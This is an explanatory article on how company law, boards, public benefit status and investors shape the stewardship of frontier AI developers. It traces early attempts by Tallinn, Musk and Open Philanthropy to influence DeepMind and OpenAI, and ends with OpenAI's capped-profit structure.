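# Company leaders and investors as stewards of AI development

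## What company leaders and investors decide, and why their character is thought to matter

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Executives at these "frontier" AI companies decide how the systems behave, when they are released to the public and who may use them, often with little outside review. Some people who work on the risks of AI conclude that the character of these executives matters a great deal, as do the questions of who appoints them and who can overrule them. On this view, a frontier AI company needs a steward, a person or body whom others trust to run the company for the benefit of people who do not own it. A related view is that investors can improve matters by funding the right founders.

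The companies also use the language of stewardship. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, it described its seven co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A mission here is the public purpose, distinct from profit, that a company writes into its founding documents. How well the idea of stewardship applies depends on what these people decide and on what others can do about those decisions under company law.

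### The decisions at issue

A company's first decision is what to train. It chooses how large a system to build and which abilities to develop, and it shapes the system's character, meaning what it helps with, what it refuses and what it does unprompted. Forethought's *The importance of AI character* compares AI companies, at least if AI advances fast, to an employer who picks the future workforce for all of humanity from a wider range of personalities than humans have ever shown. In one of its examples, an AI managing logistics for a multinational company notices a suspicious pattern in a customer's orders of DNA samples and laboratory equipment. The customer belongs to a doomsday cult and wants to make a bioweapon. Whether the AI acts on the pattern depends on how its developer trained it.

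Company leaders also decide when to release a system, which determines how much time remains for testing. They may pause training, or hold back a finished system, until staff understand a problem, but the company then loses ground to rivals that carry on. Spending on safety raises a similar conflict every week on a smaller scale, because safety research and commercial development use the same chips and some of the same researchers. A chief executive who wants more safety research usually has to take resources from a product team.

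Finally, leaders decide whom to sell to, including whether to serve armed forces and foreign governments, and whether to publish the system for anyone to run instead of selling it. They disagree in principle about publishing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that the best protection against AI getting out of control is to have it "pretty equally distributed" (TIME, *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*). Someone who believes that has a reason to publish a system that a more cautious rival would keep behind a paid service.

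Outsiders learn of a release on the day it happens, but they may never learn of a training choice or a cut in the safety budget. The decisions the public can most easily judge are therefore only some of the ones that matter.

### Who decides in an ordinary company

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under section 141 of Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board of directors manages the company or directs its management, unless the company's founding document, the certificate of incorporation, provides otherwise. Stockholders elect the directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive and the other officers. The officers run the company from day to day.

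Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director without giving a reason. Directors cannot remove one another, a rule that Delaware's Court of Chancery restated in 2010 in *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, as Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains. Stockholders normally cannot dismiss a chief executive themselves. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (2018) describes a case in which stockholders tried to do so with a signed consent. The court held the attempt ineffective because only the board had the power to hire and fire officers. Stockholders who object to the release of an AI system therefore have to replace directors and hope that the new ones act.

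Directors are fiduciaries, which the textbook publisher Lumen Learning defines as people who hold power for another's benefit. They must act with care, which includes finding out the relevant facts, and with loyalty, which means not putting private interests ahead of the company's. Delaware law treats the benefit they must serve as chiefly financial. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) describes a norm of maximising stockholders' wealth, under which profit should come before safety when the two conflict.

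Courts enforce the norm of putting shareholders' profit first less strictly than it sounds. Under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made on good information, in good faith and without a personal interest. A board that delays a release can usually argue that an accident would have cost the company more. McDonnell and Rozenshtein accept that safety-minded managers have significant leeway, and they attribute much of the pressure towards profit to custom and practice. Executives who are paid in shares also have a reason to care about the share price even without the threat of a lawsuit.

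An investor can own a large part of a company's future profit and have no say in who runs it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class A shares with one vote each and Class N shares with the same economic rights but no vote, except where the law requires one. Strategic business partners hold most of the Class N shares, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, names Google and Amazon among the holders.

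Other investors get more than an ordinary vote. A certificate of incorporation may give the holders of one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only those holders can remove those directors without cause. A venture investor's board seat commonly rests on such a right, although the director who fills it owes the company the same duties as every other director. Investors also negotiate vetoes over particular acts, typically a sale of the company, a change to its certificate, or the issue of new shares that rank ahead of existing ones. These vetoes are mainly meant to protect the investors' money, and one over the release of a product would be unusual. Even a broad veto only lets investors block actions, so they cannot use it to start a safety programme or appoint a better chief executive.

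Some investors put their vetoes in a separate contract with the company, which raises the question of how far a board may sign away its power to manage. In the 2024 *Moelis* case, Vice Chancellor Laster of Delaware's Court of Chancery held that the statute prevails over market practice. The state legislature amended the law later that year to permit more such contracts.

Investors can also have informal leverage, which is power over a company that comes from controlling things like its next funding, its computing power or its staff's alternatives, rather than from votes. Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, but Anthropic has reason to listen to them because they also supply its computing power. It plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud contracts and $110 billion on Amazon's, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi.

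### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI have each adopted the form of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with wider legal duties. This form is supposed to reduce the influence of profit on their decisions. Section 362 of *Public Benefit Corporations*, in the Delaware Code, requires a PBC to name one or more specific public benefits in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". Section 365(a) requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit.

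The statute does not weight or rank these interests, so a board may comply whether it gives the public benefit a little consideration or a great deal.

Courts give the balance only light review. Under section 365(b), directors satisfy their duties if their decision is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Section 365(c) adds that owning stock in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over the balance. Where no conflict exists, a failure to strike the balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the certificate says it does. This matters because Delaware lets companies shield directors from paying damages for many faults, but not for those two.

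The people a PBC is meant to benefit cannot enforce its public benefit purpose. Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Although humanity is the named beneficiary in Anthropic's certificate, no one can sue in that capacity.

Under Section 367, stockholders can sue over how the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) balance competing interests only if they together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and shares worth $2 million. Ordinary companies have no minimum holding for derivative suits, which are claims stockholders bring against directors on the company's behalf, according to a casebook on the open platform H2O.

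The second figure matters a great deal for a company as large as an AI developer. Reuters gave Anthropic's expected valuation as $1.5 trillion. Two per cent of that is $30 billion, which very few investors could hold, whereas $2 million is a little over 0.0001 per cent. Listing on an exchange therefore allows thousands of stockholders to sue who could not have done so before. Section 367 does not favour the public-spirited among them, though. A stockholder who thinks the board has sacrificed too much profit may sue over the balance on the same terms as one who thinks it has sacrificed too little, and courts review both claims under the same lenient standard.

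The public benefit corporation (PBC) form does protect directors who want to put something ahead of money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in the Associated Press story *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to stockholders, because it was so far above their advisers' estimate of the company's worth. The directors of a PBC could have weighed the other considerations and declined.

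McDonnell and Rozenshtein doubt that the PBC form achieves much by itself, because a company can treat the public purpose as a pretext and neither the duties nor the disclosure rules would do much to stop it. They predicted that PBC status would be a "fig leaf" for OpenAI if it gave up nonprofit control. Experience offers little evidence against their view, since earlier listed PBCs, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller and make nothing comparably dangerous. The statute permits a PBC's directors to put the mission first but gives them almost no enforceable obligation to do so. Whether they do depends on who they are and who chose them.

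### The argument in four premises

The case for caring about company leaders can be set out as follows.

1. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems.
2. They take the important decisions before any law does.
3. Their leaders differ in ways that change those decisions.
4. Someone is in a position to choose these leaders or to restrain them.

The argument depends on all four. If many companies could build the same systems, one restrained leader would change little. If nobody can choose or restrain the leaders, their character may matter a great deal, but others would have no way to influence the outcome through it.

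The usual evidence that the field is small is the amount of money needed to compete. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, as thezvi reports from its filing. But it still held about $132 billion of that in cash and short-term investments. The net cost of reaching the front had therefore been much lower than the total raised, and more newcomers could perhaps afford it. Future costs look higher, since thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. The time others take to catch up is better evidence. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, pointed in the Associated Press story to competition from open-source Chinese models that will probably answer any request. If one company withholds an ability that appears elsewhere a few months later, its leader's restraint has delayed that ability by a few months.

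McDonnell and Rozenshtein give several reasons to expect regulation to come late. Regulators know less than the companies and may come to depend on them to understand the risks. Research can move abroad. Governments that want AI for military use may not want to slow it down. A case in which a legal requirement, rather than a company's own choice, stopped or changed a release would be evidence against the premise. McDonnell and Rozenshtein also worry that unusual company structures will lull regulators into doing less than they should. If so, faith in good leaders would itself help delay regulation.

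The claim that leaders differ rests heavily on personal testimony. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"* appears on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want the development of ever more capable AI to stop. By 2025, at least one of the two had dealt with every leading laboratory head. They found that only Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind consistently kept his word, and thought he had made fewer destructive decisions than the rest. They have low confidence in this judgement and call it purely relative, and their remedy is for people outside the companies to refuse them.

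Such differences may not survive competition. Helen Toner, who sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed its chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, told TIME that AI teams had to cut corners on several occasions to launch before a rival. She also said that leaders' public idealism often differed from the business logic behind their decisions. McDonnell and Rozenshtein similarly argue that organisations that resist the profit motive must compete for capital and engineers with those that do not, and tend to become like them.

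Better evidence on whether leaders' character matters would come from comparing cases. Two leaders might face the same choice at about the same time, and only one might choose caution despite its disadvantages. Or a company might behave differently after changing its leader, while its competition stayed the same. Speeches are weak evidence because any leader can make them, whatever their character. Even if leaders behaved almost identically, some doubt would remain, since character might matter mainly in emergencies, and the record contains few of them.

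Company law is clear about who can choose and restrain leaders, but those powers do not always hold in practice. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, yet he was back within about a week. There is good reason to think such a power works when someone has used it against a leader's wishes and the decision has held. Repeated failures would be evidence that it does not work. Long disuse is harder to interpret, because an unused power may be an effective deterrent or may be worthless.

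For investors, this last premise depends on more conditions. A values-aligned investor backs a company both for the return and to make its conduct safer or better. For that to work, the investor must recognise good leaders in advance, and the investment must have additionality, meaning that it changes what would otherwise have happened. The investor must also either keep some influence afterwards or have picked leaders who will not need correcting.

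These conditions conflict. McDonnell and Rozenshtein note that OpenAI sought $6.5 billion in its 2024 funding round and investors offered more. Any one of them could have withdrawn without leaving the company short of its target. An investor is hardest to replace early, when few others will invest, but at that stage the founders have made few decisions by which to judge them. Money also speeds a company up, whatever the investor's motives. The strongest evidence for the investor's case would be a company that could not have raised the money elsewhere, or a condition in the original deal that changed a decision years later.

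### Character, structure and the measurement of wisdom

A leader's character, meaning honesty, judgement and restraint, can make a company behave well, and so can the votes, board seats, vetoes and laws that allow other people to refuse the leader. People who admire a founder often treat the founder's character as a reason to relax these checks. Under the arrangement in Anthropic's filing, the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so public stockholders cannot outvote them on those matters. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a Los Angeles Times commentary, concludes that these stockholders will have to take it on faith that the founders will do right by humanity.

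Leaders who are protected from investors are freer to act on their vices as well as their virtues. McDonnell and Rozenshtein observe that a board free of stockholder pressure can plan further ahead, but is also hard to correct if it goes wrong through self-dealing, incompetence or a mistaken idea of its mission. They find some encouragement in Denmark, where nonprofit foundations own a number of ordinary businesses. Most studies show these businesses performing about as well financially as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk. There is less evidence on their social conduct, but it also tends to be favourable. These businesses show that a company can prosper without stockholders in charge, but they are weaker evidence about AI companies, which need far more outside capital and face fiercer competition.

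Good rules and good character cannot replace each other. Rules remain in force after a founder with good judgement leaves. But they cover only what their drafters foresaw, and people have to apply them. A director who would never vote against the chief executive provides no check, even if the board has wide powers. A leader may also have some good traits without others, such as honesty without good judgement, or shrewdness without restraint. Outsiders can test honesty by comparing a leader's statements with later facts, and restraint by looking at what the leader gave up.

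Judgement is the hardest to assess, because that requires knowing whether the outcome was wise. Profit is easier to assess because it has a standard unit, is reported at set intervals and is audited. Kreps doubts that people inside Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" are well placed even to define the public benefit, but the PBC statute still leaves the definition to them. Section 366 requires a statement to stockholders at least every two years, but the board sets the objectives, picks the standards and assesses the results. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or submit it to an outside body unless its own certificate or bylaws require that.

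Better reporting would solve only part of the problem, because outcomes do not reliably show whether a decision was good. If a company withholds a dangerous system, the harm it prevented never appears, and critics can say there was none to prevent. If it releases one and nothing goes wrong, the decision looks sound. Results also depend on what rivals do, so even a careful company may see the outcome it feared, while a careless one may escape it. Anthropic warns investors that it cannot assure them it will achieve its purpose.

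For Kreps, the real test comes when the public benefit becomes expensive. The costs are easier to count because they usually leave evidence, such as a contract the company turned down, a launch it postponed while a competitor went ahead, or an investor who left. It is often also possible to establish who had the power to refuse and whether they used it.

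## 2010–2018: early backers seek influence over DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis and others founded in Britain in 2010, was the first frontier AI company that people tried to influence by investing in it. Its founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and reason across as wide a range of tasks as a person can. Some of its first investors already feared such a system and bought shares hoping to learn about the project or have some say in it.

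### Three investors in DeepMind

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, made his money as a founding engineer of the calling service Skype. In 2007 he found an online essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky and then spent most of a year reading his other work, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*. Yudkowsky's writing convinced him that an AI more capable than people might wipe out humanity. Tallinn gave Yudkowsky's research institute $5,000 and later more than $600,000.

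Tallinn then became an early backer and board member of DeepMind, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. By his own account, his fund joined the second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, which gave him almost no power in a shareholder vote. His board seat gave him more influence, because a director sees the company's plans and can argue about them, but he still had only one vote. Tallinn told Popular Science he hoped AI researchers would act like the scientists who banded together after Hiroshima to try to limit nuclear testing. Persuading researchers from inside a company would fit that hope. He later invested in Anthropic too, but according to Semafor's headline, he thinks he failed.

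Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, invested in DeepMind before Tallinn did, after meeting Hassabis at an event run by Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel's foundation has given that institute $1.6 million. But venture funds normally invest for financial return, so the gifts are weak evidence that he backed DeepMind for safety reasons.

Of DeepMind's early backers, Elon Musk was the clearest that he had invested to keep watch on AI. He met Hassabis in 2012 and showed him round his rocket factory, where Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats to civilisation. Isaacson (2023) writes in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* that Musk soon invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor it. Musk said on CNBC in 2014 that he liked to "keep an eye" on AI and was not after a profit (Fortune, 2017). He later told Vanity Fair that the investment had given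 him "more visibility" into the speed of progress (quoted in Inverse).

Musk's shares gave him information but no means of acting on it. He may have helped bring about the outcome he feared. Isaacson reports that a few weeks after talking with Hassabis, Musk described DeepMind to his friend Larry Page, who ran Google. Page dismissed his worries and asked why it would matter if machines one day surpassed people. It is unclear whether that conversation led to Google's later offer for DeepMind.

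### The sale to Google and the ethics board

At the end of 2013, Musk heard that Google planned to buy DeepMind. A small shareholder cannot normally stop the others from selling, so he and a friend, Luke Nosek, tried to raise money to block the deal. They spent an hour on a call to Hassabis, in which Musk told him, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." The attempt failed, and Google announced the purchase in January 2014. The sale turned the investors' shares into cash and ended any influence that came with them.

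As part of the sale, Google agreed to set up a board to oversee the ethics and safety of DeepMind's work. Isaacson calls it a "safety council" and says that Page agreed to include Musk. The council met once, at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Page and Hassabis attended, along with Eric Schmidt, Google's chairman, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Musk came away convinced that the council was a sham.

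Hassabis had a different complaint about Musk and Hoffman, who went on to help found OpenAI, a rival laboratory. Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, as quoted in the LessWrong essay *Book review*, describes Hassabis as angry that the two men had listened to DeepMind's plans as guests and then used them to "double-cross him". Both accounts come from people with a stake in the quarrel, and both may be partly true. Google had little reason to create a body that could restrain it, and DeepMind had little reason to confide in overseers who might become competitors.

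A condition of sale may give more influence than a small shareholding, because a seller can refuse to close the deal without it. It is harder to enforce after the sale. Google then owned DeepMind, and the founders who had asked for the promise were Google employees. They could have sued, but it is hard to say what a court would have awarded them for a committee that seldom met. Neither side published the terms, so outsiders could not tell whether Google had broken them.

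DeepMind's managers later negotiated with Google for more independence, with proposals that included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. The managers had no legal right to independence, so Alphabet risked little by refusing unless they were prepared to leave, and a founder who left would give up the position from which he hoped to protect the project.

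Much then depended on Hassabis, whom Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rated the most reliable of the laboratory heads. That protection lasted only while he ran the company. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that he stepped aside as chief executive in August 2026 for a role more focused on science. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior colleague, said that DeepMind's mission "does not change" and that the company had to operate with "absolute intention and velocity".

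### OpenAI as a nonprofit

After the council's one meeting, Musk held a series of dinners about ways to counter Google. He also met President Obama in May 2015 and suggested regulating AI. He thought Obama understood the danger but would not act on it. Musk then turned to Sam Altman, a software entrepreneur, and the two decided to start a nonprofit research laboratory.

According to Isaacson, they considered whether a few AI systems under large corporations would be safer than many independent ones, and decided that many systems would check one another. Musk therefore wanted OpenAI to publish its software for anyone to build on. Hassabis held nearly the opposite view. He hoped to bring the best developers together in a single team, which could take its time because it would have no close rival. The choice between these approaches depends largely on whether anyone can be trusted to run that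 team. Musk did not trust Page to run it, and his solution, OpenAI, became a competitor to DeepMind.

When the founders announced OpenAI in December 2015, they said it would fund research for non-commercial uses and spend up to $1 billion, though slowly at first (Fortune, 2015). In their founding statement, they wrote that the world would need a leading laboratory able to put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest" (quoted in Fortune, 2017). The nonprofit form was meant to make that possible. A nonprofit has no stockholders, so nobody can buy control of it or sue it for neglecting profit.

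Altman had described the planned board in an email to Musk that November. It would consist of Musk, Altman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts would mention this rule. Investors rarely obtain such a veto over releases, and the founders would hold this one over themselves, since they would fill most of the seats and choose the other members. Musk replied that the structure did not seem optimal and that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better.

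OpenAI (2024) published that exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, one of several posts about its legal dispute with Musk. The posts are the fullest public source for what follows, but OpenAI chose what to include, and Musk draws the opposite conclusion from some of the same documents in his court filings.

Musk sought influence over OpenAI by donating money and co-chairing its board. Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk urged them to announce $1 billion so as not to sound hopeless, and wrote that he would cover whatever others did not provide. According to another post by OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* puts Musk's total at $38 million. It also reports that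 his suit over OpenAI's shift toward profit ended in May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late.

A donor to a nonprofit receives no shares or vote and has only a limited ability to enforce its purpose in court. But Musk had informal leverage because he could threaten to stop giving, and the threat grew more serious as the laboratory's costs rose. According to Brockman's notes from November 2017, Musk said he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash.

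### Who would control a for-profit OpenAI

By early 2017 the founders had concluded that progress depended on computing power and that they would need billions of dollars to buy it. Sutskever wrote to Musk in July that OpenAI should expand from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train AI systems, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. Donors had never offered close to that much, but investors might, so the founders discussed a company that could sell shares. Brockman proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, then become a for-profit business making AI and hardware, and at some unknown date become a government project.

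Musk agreed with the general direction. After OpenAI's system beat leading human players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2 in August, he called the win "the triggering event" for the next step. Notes of a September call, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), show him looking for a way to turn the nonprofit into either a public benefit corporation, which the group loosely called a "B-corp", or an ordinary company that stayed "essentially philanthropic". His wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose on 15 September.

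The dispute was over control. Musk wanted to be chief executive and hold between 50% and 60% of the shares, according to a message from Shivon Zilis, his go-between with OpenAI. In an email that month, Musk proposed appointing four directors himself, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would fill three more seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or even 16 members. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

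Another clause would have let Musk keep his control for as long as he chose. The board could add or remove a particular director only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, which meant six on a board of seven. Musk's four appointees could therefore have blocked every newcomer who would have diluted his majority, and nobody could have removed them without their help. He may have fully intended to give up control, and he told the others that boards of sensible people almost never come down to a single vote.

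On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said that he did not want such control, but his conduct in the talks had shown them how much control mattered to him. They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, so they thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to dismiss if that would let them keep working with him.

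Musk had argued that Sutskever and Brockman's power to leave was the best check on him. They disagreed, arguing that once a company is close to AGI, it matters more than any individual who might leave. Their objection applies to other staff too. Researchers are hard to replace while the central ideas are still missing, but a company that already has a powerful system can continue without some of its researchers.

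The email's senders were nearly as doubtful about Altman. They asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, noted that his stated reasons had changed, and wondered whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control earlier. OpenAI says that it came close to accepting Musk's terms before refusing them.

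Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying, since otherwise he was "just being a fool" who paid for their start-up. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries and running costs, so Musk had less leverage than his share of the donations suggested.

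In early October, according to OpenAI, Zilis relayed new terms from Musk. He wanted two more board seats, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some period, and an agreement not to recruit colleagues if they left. The two considered the terms but never accepted them. They were also hiding some of their thinking. In November, Brockman wrote in his journal that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that converting the nonprofit into a company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

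Musk's lawyers quoted the second remark as evidence that the founders had deceived him. OpenAI replies that Brockman was considering an offer he later refused, and that he and Sutskever had told Musk and his staff that they preferred a public benefit corporation. The surrounding entries support part of this defence, since they show that Brockman was reluctant to promise loyalty to the nonprofit in case he later broke the promise. In them, he also admits that Musk could "correctly" say that the founders had not been honest with him in the end about still wanting a for-profit without him.

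Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, which could immediately provide a large budget. Sutskever and Brockman had already objected that Tesla's duty to maximise its shareholders' return conflicted with OpenAI's mission, and the staff did not want to work at Tesla. On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He resigned as co-chair in February and said he would pursue AGI at Tesla. In December he put OpenAI's chance of remaining relevant without a dramatic change at 0%, and told the founders to raise billions of dollars a year immediately "or forget it".

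Musk also wanted to be chief executive and grew frustrated when two co-founders said he would hold too much power, according to both OpenAI's posts and *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, a news agency report published by ABC News. Altman eventually became chief executive.

The two people who refused Musk had little money, while he had, by his own estimate, provided most of OpenAI's funding. Their position was stronger because Musk had no shares, could not outvote the others, and would have had difficulty building the laboratory without its leading researchers. The refusal kept him from gaining control, but OpenAI lost its largest donor when its costs were about to climb, and it still needed billions of dollars. In a January email, Brockman told Musk that there was an appetite for donations but a "very large appetite" for investments. Brockman still wanted to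 try to remain a nonprofit, because the laboratory's "fiduciary duty should be to humanity".

### Open Philanthropy's board seat

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, sought influence over OpenAI through a grant and a board seat. In March 2017 it recommended giving OpenAI $30 million, at $10 million a year. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee safety and governance work with one other director.

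OpenAI had asked only about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy made a larger offer because it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Very few organisations outside universities and government were trying to build transformative AI, advancing the field and employing top researchers, and Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind fit this description best. Such companies would influence whether talented people saw safety research as a respectable career, and they would help shape policy if powerful AI arrived soon. Open Philanthropy thought it could arrive within 20 years. In that case OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that only studied the risks, so even a small chance of influencing it could justify the grant.

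Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had not always agreed about how to make AI safe. Open Philanthropy doubted OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because some breakthroughs might need to stay secret. By 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement, and it described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned" with it. About six months later, two of those leaders told the other two that they could not fully trust their motives.

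The seat gave Karnofsky one vote and regular access. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), for analysis of future policy problems and for high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy's published account of the grant mentions no veto and no conditions on how OpenAI spent the money. Open Philanthropy's remaining leverage was that it could decline to renew the grant after three years.

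Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties probably helped Karnofsky learn what was happening inside OpenAI. They also made the decision to award the grant less independent, since Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers in deciding that OpenAI was one of the two leading candidates.

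The fight over control began within months of Karnofsky's arrival and concerned the subject he was to oversee. OpenAI has published emails in which Musk and three co-founders bargain over control, with Zilis as go-between, and Karnofsky's name does not appear in them. This suggests that a formal seat may give its holder little influence when the founders and the largest donor settle the main questions privately. The evidence is weak, though, because OpenAI selected the emails and blacked out some of the recipients.

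Open Philanthropy had said it would ask whether the partnership concretely changed what OpenAI did. People sympathetic to the grant concede that this is hard to establish for any single director, but they say Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the board seat had let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early stage, and acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has made the world worse.

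Critics say that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant gave money and respectability to OpenAI, which went on to speed up the race to build AGI. How much blame the grant deserves depends on how much difference it made. Defenders recall that Altman invited Open Philanthropy to join and would not have minded a refusal, which implies that OpenAI would have gone ahead anyway. That answers much of the charge that the grant created a dangerous company. It also makes it harder to claim that the grant bought a seat with real power, because OpenAI would have had less reason to listen to a donor whose money it could do without.

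Other critics accept the original bargain but object that Open Philanthropy did too little to keep the board seat. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. The published account of the grant includes no right for Open Philanthropy to name his successor. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board that year, but not as Open Philanthropy's representative.

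## 2019–2023: capped returns, chosen investors and what their money could change

OpenAI's founders thought they needed more computing power than donations could pay for, but they did not want an ordinary company that would put its investors first. In March 2019 they announced a compromise in which the nonprofit would control a for-profit company whose investors could earn only a limited multiple of what they put in. Two years later, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which set no limit on returns but took most of its early money from people who feared advanced AI.

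### OpenAI's capped-profit company

OpenAI set up the new company as a limited partnership, a form in which investors supply money and leave management to others. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Investors and employees held stakes in it but had no say over the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold such stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay investors.

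The partnership agreement put the nonprofit's charitable purposes ahead of maximising profit for the other partners, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review. OpenAI also advised investors to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation". That warning would probably have had little legal effect by itself, but together with the agreement it made it hard for an investor to claim later that OpenAI had promised a profit.

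OpenAI negotiated a cap on returns with each investor in advance. Investors in the first round could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to offer lower caps later, when investors would be taking less risk.

Suppose an investor puts in $10 million for 1% of whatever the company pays out, and later funding rounds do not reduce her share. She can receive at most $1 billion, including her original $10 million.

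| Total the company pays out | 1% share before the cap | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives from her share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million | nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

The cap doesn't affect her until the company has paid out $100 billion, or $200 billion if later rounds halved her share. With her original share and a cap of 20 times her investment, she would reach the limit of $200 million once the company had paid out $20 billion.

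Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, compared a hundredfold return to the return on an early investment in a company that does extremely well. Some critics concluded that the cap was too high to matter to investors. That was reasonable in 2019, but investors later pressed OpenAI to remove the caps, which suggests that they had come to expect returns large enough for the caps to limit.

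The caps on later investors are uncertain because OpenAI has not published them. Microsoft was not part of the first round, and OpenAI said later investors would have different caps (Fortune, 2019). Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to the online note *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. The Harvard chapter assumes that Microsoft could receive 100 times its $13 billion, or $1.3 trillion. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, cites a rumour that the return on Microsoft's first $1 billion was capped at 20 times. If the same multiple applied to the full $13 billion, Microsoft's limit would be $260 billion. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would let the caps rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 20 times would pass 120 times within ten years.

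Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, identifies two purposes for the cap in OpenAI's announcements. It was meant to pass most of the wealth from a very successful company to the public, and to make investors and employees less inclined to chase profit at the expense of safety. The cap was better suited to sharing wealth, since the nonprofit would receive any returns above it whatever the investors wanted. It could change investors' behaviour only if it affected money they expected to receive and they cared mainly about that money.

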